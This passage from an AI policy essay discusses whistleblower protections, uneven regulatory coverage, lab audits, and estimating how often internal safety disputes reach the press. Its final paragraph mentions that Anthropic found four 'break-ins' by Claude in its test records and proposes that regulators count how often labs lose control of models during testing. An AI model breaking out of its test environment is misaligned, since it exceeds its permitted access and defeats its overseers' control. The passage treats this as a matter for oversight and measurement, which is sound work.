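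The whistleblower clauses are somewhat broader. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, California and Illinois protect certain employees who tell the authorities about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. The protection applies even if no disaster has happened. But California's clause covers only staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower laws.

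Laws also cover developers unevenly. New York's rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, while Z.ai's 2024 revenue was roughly $43 million. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to remove unlawful content, adjust their models where necessary and report to the authorities, but those reports mainly concern content. As more American information becomes public, the coverage gap between the two countries could easily grow.

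Audits are more promising for comparing labs. An auditor can ask each company the same questions every year, read internal records and interview staff who would never call a journalist. How much this helps outsiders will depend on what the auditors examine and publish. An auditor who checks only that a company ran the tests in its safety framework may never ask whether anyone objected to the results.

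Auditors may also lack independence, because companies usually choose and pay them. Dyck and colleagues found that far more fraud emerged at clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, once new auditors and suspicious outsiders examined them. This doesn't separate the effect of changing auditors from that of general suspicion, but it's a reason to have AI labs change auditors regularly.

Good audits could also replace guesses about the disclosure chance with estimates. Suppose auditors found 20 cases at Lab A in which managers had overruled a safety objection, and the press had already reported eight of them. Lab A's disclosure chance for that kind of event would be about 40%. If the press had reported one of 20 such cases at Lab B, its disclosure chance would be about 5%. Anyone could then use the two figures in the reversal test. The auditors would have to find the cases without relying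 on press reports. Otherwise, they would mostly find cases that were already public and overestimate the disclosure chance.

Regulators could try something similar before 2028. Anthropic found Claude's four break-ins by searching its own test records. A regulator could ask every large developer to run the same search over the same period, and publish how many records each one checked and how many break-ins it found. Outsiders could then compare how often labs lose control of their models during testing.
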